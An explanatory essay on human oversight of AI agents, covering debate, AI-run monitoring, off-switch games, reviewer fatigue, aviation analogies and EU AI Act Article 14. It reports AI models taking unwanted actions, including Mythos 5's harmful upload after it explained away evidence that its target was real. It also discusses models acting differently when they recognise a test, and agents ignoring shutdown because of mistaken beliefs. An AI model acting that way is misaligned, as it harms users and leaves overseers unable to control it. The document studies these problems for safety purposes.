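OpenAI sometimes leaves the final decision to an ordinary user. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks whose unwanted actions led the company to suspend internal access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. This gives the user more information than a permission prompt that shows a single command, but the user still has to resist letting the model finish the task.

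### Supervising AI that people cannot check

People struggle to review a model's work when it is too long or too advanced. Researchers call the search for solutions *scalable oversight*. One proposal, iterated amplification, breaks a hard question into parts that a person can answer with AI help. A new model learns from the combined answers and then helps with harder questions. In another proposal, debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Debate relies on the idea that a person can spot a flaw more easily when an opponent points it out.

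Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and judges who had not read the story chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. However, the story contained the correct answer, and the debaters could quote the text. If both debaters start from the same false premise, as two copies of a model with the same prompt might, neither has a reason to bring it up.

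AI already supervises AI on a scale that people couldn't manage. To look for more incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million session records for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. Reviewing those by hand, at one minute each, would occupy about 77 people for a year. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier AI-assisted search, with about 141,000 records to cover, had missed a whole set of sessions, including the one with the fourth incident. The larger search covers those sessions but still relies on Claude to recognize misbehaviour by Claude.

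### Agents that ask when they are unsure

A different approach gives the agent a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Let *u* be the value of the action to the person, which the robot does not know. Acting is worth the average of *u*, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, letting the person decide is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is at least as much as either alternative. The result depends on the robot being uncertain about what the person wants and expecting the person to decide well.

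The same reasoning can be applied to the PyPI upload, with a small cost for asking. Suppose the upload is worth 1 if the internet is simulated and −10 if it is real, asking costs 0.2, and the person always answers correctly. If the agent thinks the internet is real with probability *p*:

- Acting is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*.
- Asking is worth (1 − *p*) − 0.2.

The agent should ask when 10*p* is greater than 0.2, which means when *p* is above 2 percent. In one of Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1 to 2 percent or less. With the values in this example, that revision would change the decision from asking to acting.

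A false belief can therefore remove an agent's reason to ask, even if the agent cares about the harm. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) similarly shows that errors in an agent's model of human preferences can lead it to ignore a shutdown command. An unreliable reviewer also weakens the incentive to ask. If the reviewer catches only 14 percent of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment did, the benefit of asking falls to 1.4*p*, and the agent should ask only if it estimates the risk at more than about one in seven.

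*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a long series of decisions in which both sides learn. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the person either trusts or oversees it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks.

Overman and Bayati's central result is that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the person worse off. The agent's total value is a shared part plus a private part that its choices don't affect. The person's total is the same shared part plus a different private part. If the agent gains 3 by acting instead of asking, the shared part must have risen by 3, so the person receives that gain too. The person's private part could still fall, so Overman and Bayati add a condition to rule out a net loss, based on the idea that asking is a burden. They don't assume that these conditions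 hold naturally, and expect designers to set the rewards to meet them.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid where lava had been added after its training. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the goal and chose a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the overseer when it was near lava, and it reached its goal without touching any. In more realistic tests, with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock, the system reduced safety violations. Language models played both the agent and the human, so the tests show that the two roles can be learned but don't show how people would perform them.

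The mathematics also assumes the agent can fully observe its situation. An agent that mistook lava for solid ground would have no reason to ask, and under the game's rules nobody could stop it. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to study what makes an agent defer when forcing it is impractical. For an agent like Mythos 5, the laboratories' blocks and halts are safer because they work even if the agent sees nothing wrong.

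### Preserving people's ability to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents gradually damage the abilities people need to oversee them. A user has to pursue a goal while also following the agent's plan, judging each step and imagining what could go wrong. The agent produces text faster than the user can read it, so the user relies on shortcuts. For example, the paper cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Even a user who reads the plan carefully can therefore miss what the agent later does.

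Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on people's reactions, so if tired users approve bad actions and those approvals become training data, the next model may learn that such actions are acceptable.

The paper recommends that developers slow users down at important moments and help them catch up with what an agent has done. It also recommends that organizations teach reviewers to recognize fatigue, rotate them between tasks and preserve their skill in the underlying work. It is a position paper and does not test these remedies. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. An experiment that followed the same reviewers for a year and tested them regularly without AI would be more convincing.

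Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organization would need to keep in reserve. If it loses 10 percent of its checking ability each quarter and new training takes four quarters to have an effect, the existing staff must get through three rounds of losses. To still have the minimum ability after those losses, the organization must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times that minimum, which is a reserve of 37 percent.

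In their model, the organization with the best automatic checker must spend about 15 percent more to guarantee that people catch at least half of the errors during any breakdown of the checker. Organizations with weaker checkers spend nothing extra, because they already keep enough skilled people. If reviewers accept false alarms on 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent while the checker is down, the share of errors they catch at the start of the breakdown rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

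None of the changes in the table above gives reviewers regular practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have given senior staff the right to stop a model, but the people who investigate an alert depend heavily on the software that raised it.

### What AI writers take from aviation

Writers on AI safety use aviation both to recommend human control and to warn against relying on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident. It examines the tendency to trust automation too much through three cases: Tesla drivers, the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing, and the US Army's and Navy's use of air-defence systems. It recommends consistent design, organizational rules that suit the technology, and standards for what users must understand.

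CSET's emphasis on consistency suits AI agents, since an update can change their behaviour overnight. Pilots had a similar problem with MCAS, which Boeing added without telling them. But the study's lessons mainly concern people who trust a machine too much, and in the Mythos 5 case the machine itself relied too much on a false statement. Better-informed users would not have helped, because the test ran for hours with nobody taking part.

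The comparison with MCAS also doesn't extend to the repair. Boeing could fix much of the problem by making the software compare two sensors. Mythos 5 already had the contrary evidence and explained it away, and adding more evidence barely changed its behavior. Engineers can calculate how a voting rule will respond to a false reading, but no comparable rule describes how a language model weighs one sentence against another.

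Testing is also harder for AI models than for an aircraft's flight computer, because a model can recognize that it is in a simulation and may behave differently. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident and found that two newer models did something severely harmful in about 30 percent of attempts, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about how far it applies to real systems.

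Aviation regulators can also learn from aircraft that stay in service for years. The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours when investigators counted how often the faulty filter had failed. AI companies replace their models within months, and Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models. OpenAI cites this problem in its September guidelines. It is working towards safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but expects to have trouble matching their rigour because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

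Aviation has an advantage over AI in who investigates incidents. A government agency examined Qantas 72, but AI companies have largely investigated themselves and chosen which outsiders to invite. Anthropic has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, broad access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot with METR and three other groups. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access in the pilot appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

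### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can get credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
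- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

This list covers most of what human authority requires, including information and a physical means to intervene. Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law does not explicitly require enough time for each decision, but a reviewer with a few seconds per case could hardly do what Article 14 describes.

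The duty in Article 14 depends on how an organization uses AI, not on how powerful the model is. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database, and the article would not normally apply to a laboratory's tests of an unreleased model. It therefore has little bearing on the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. A bank could appoint experienced loan officers to oversee its system in 2027 and still have them in the role years later, when they no longer assess loans themselves.
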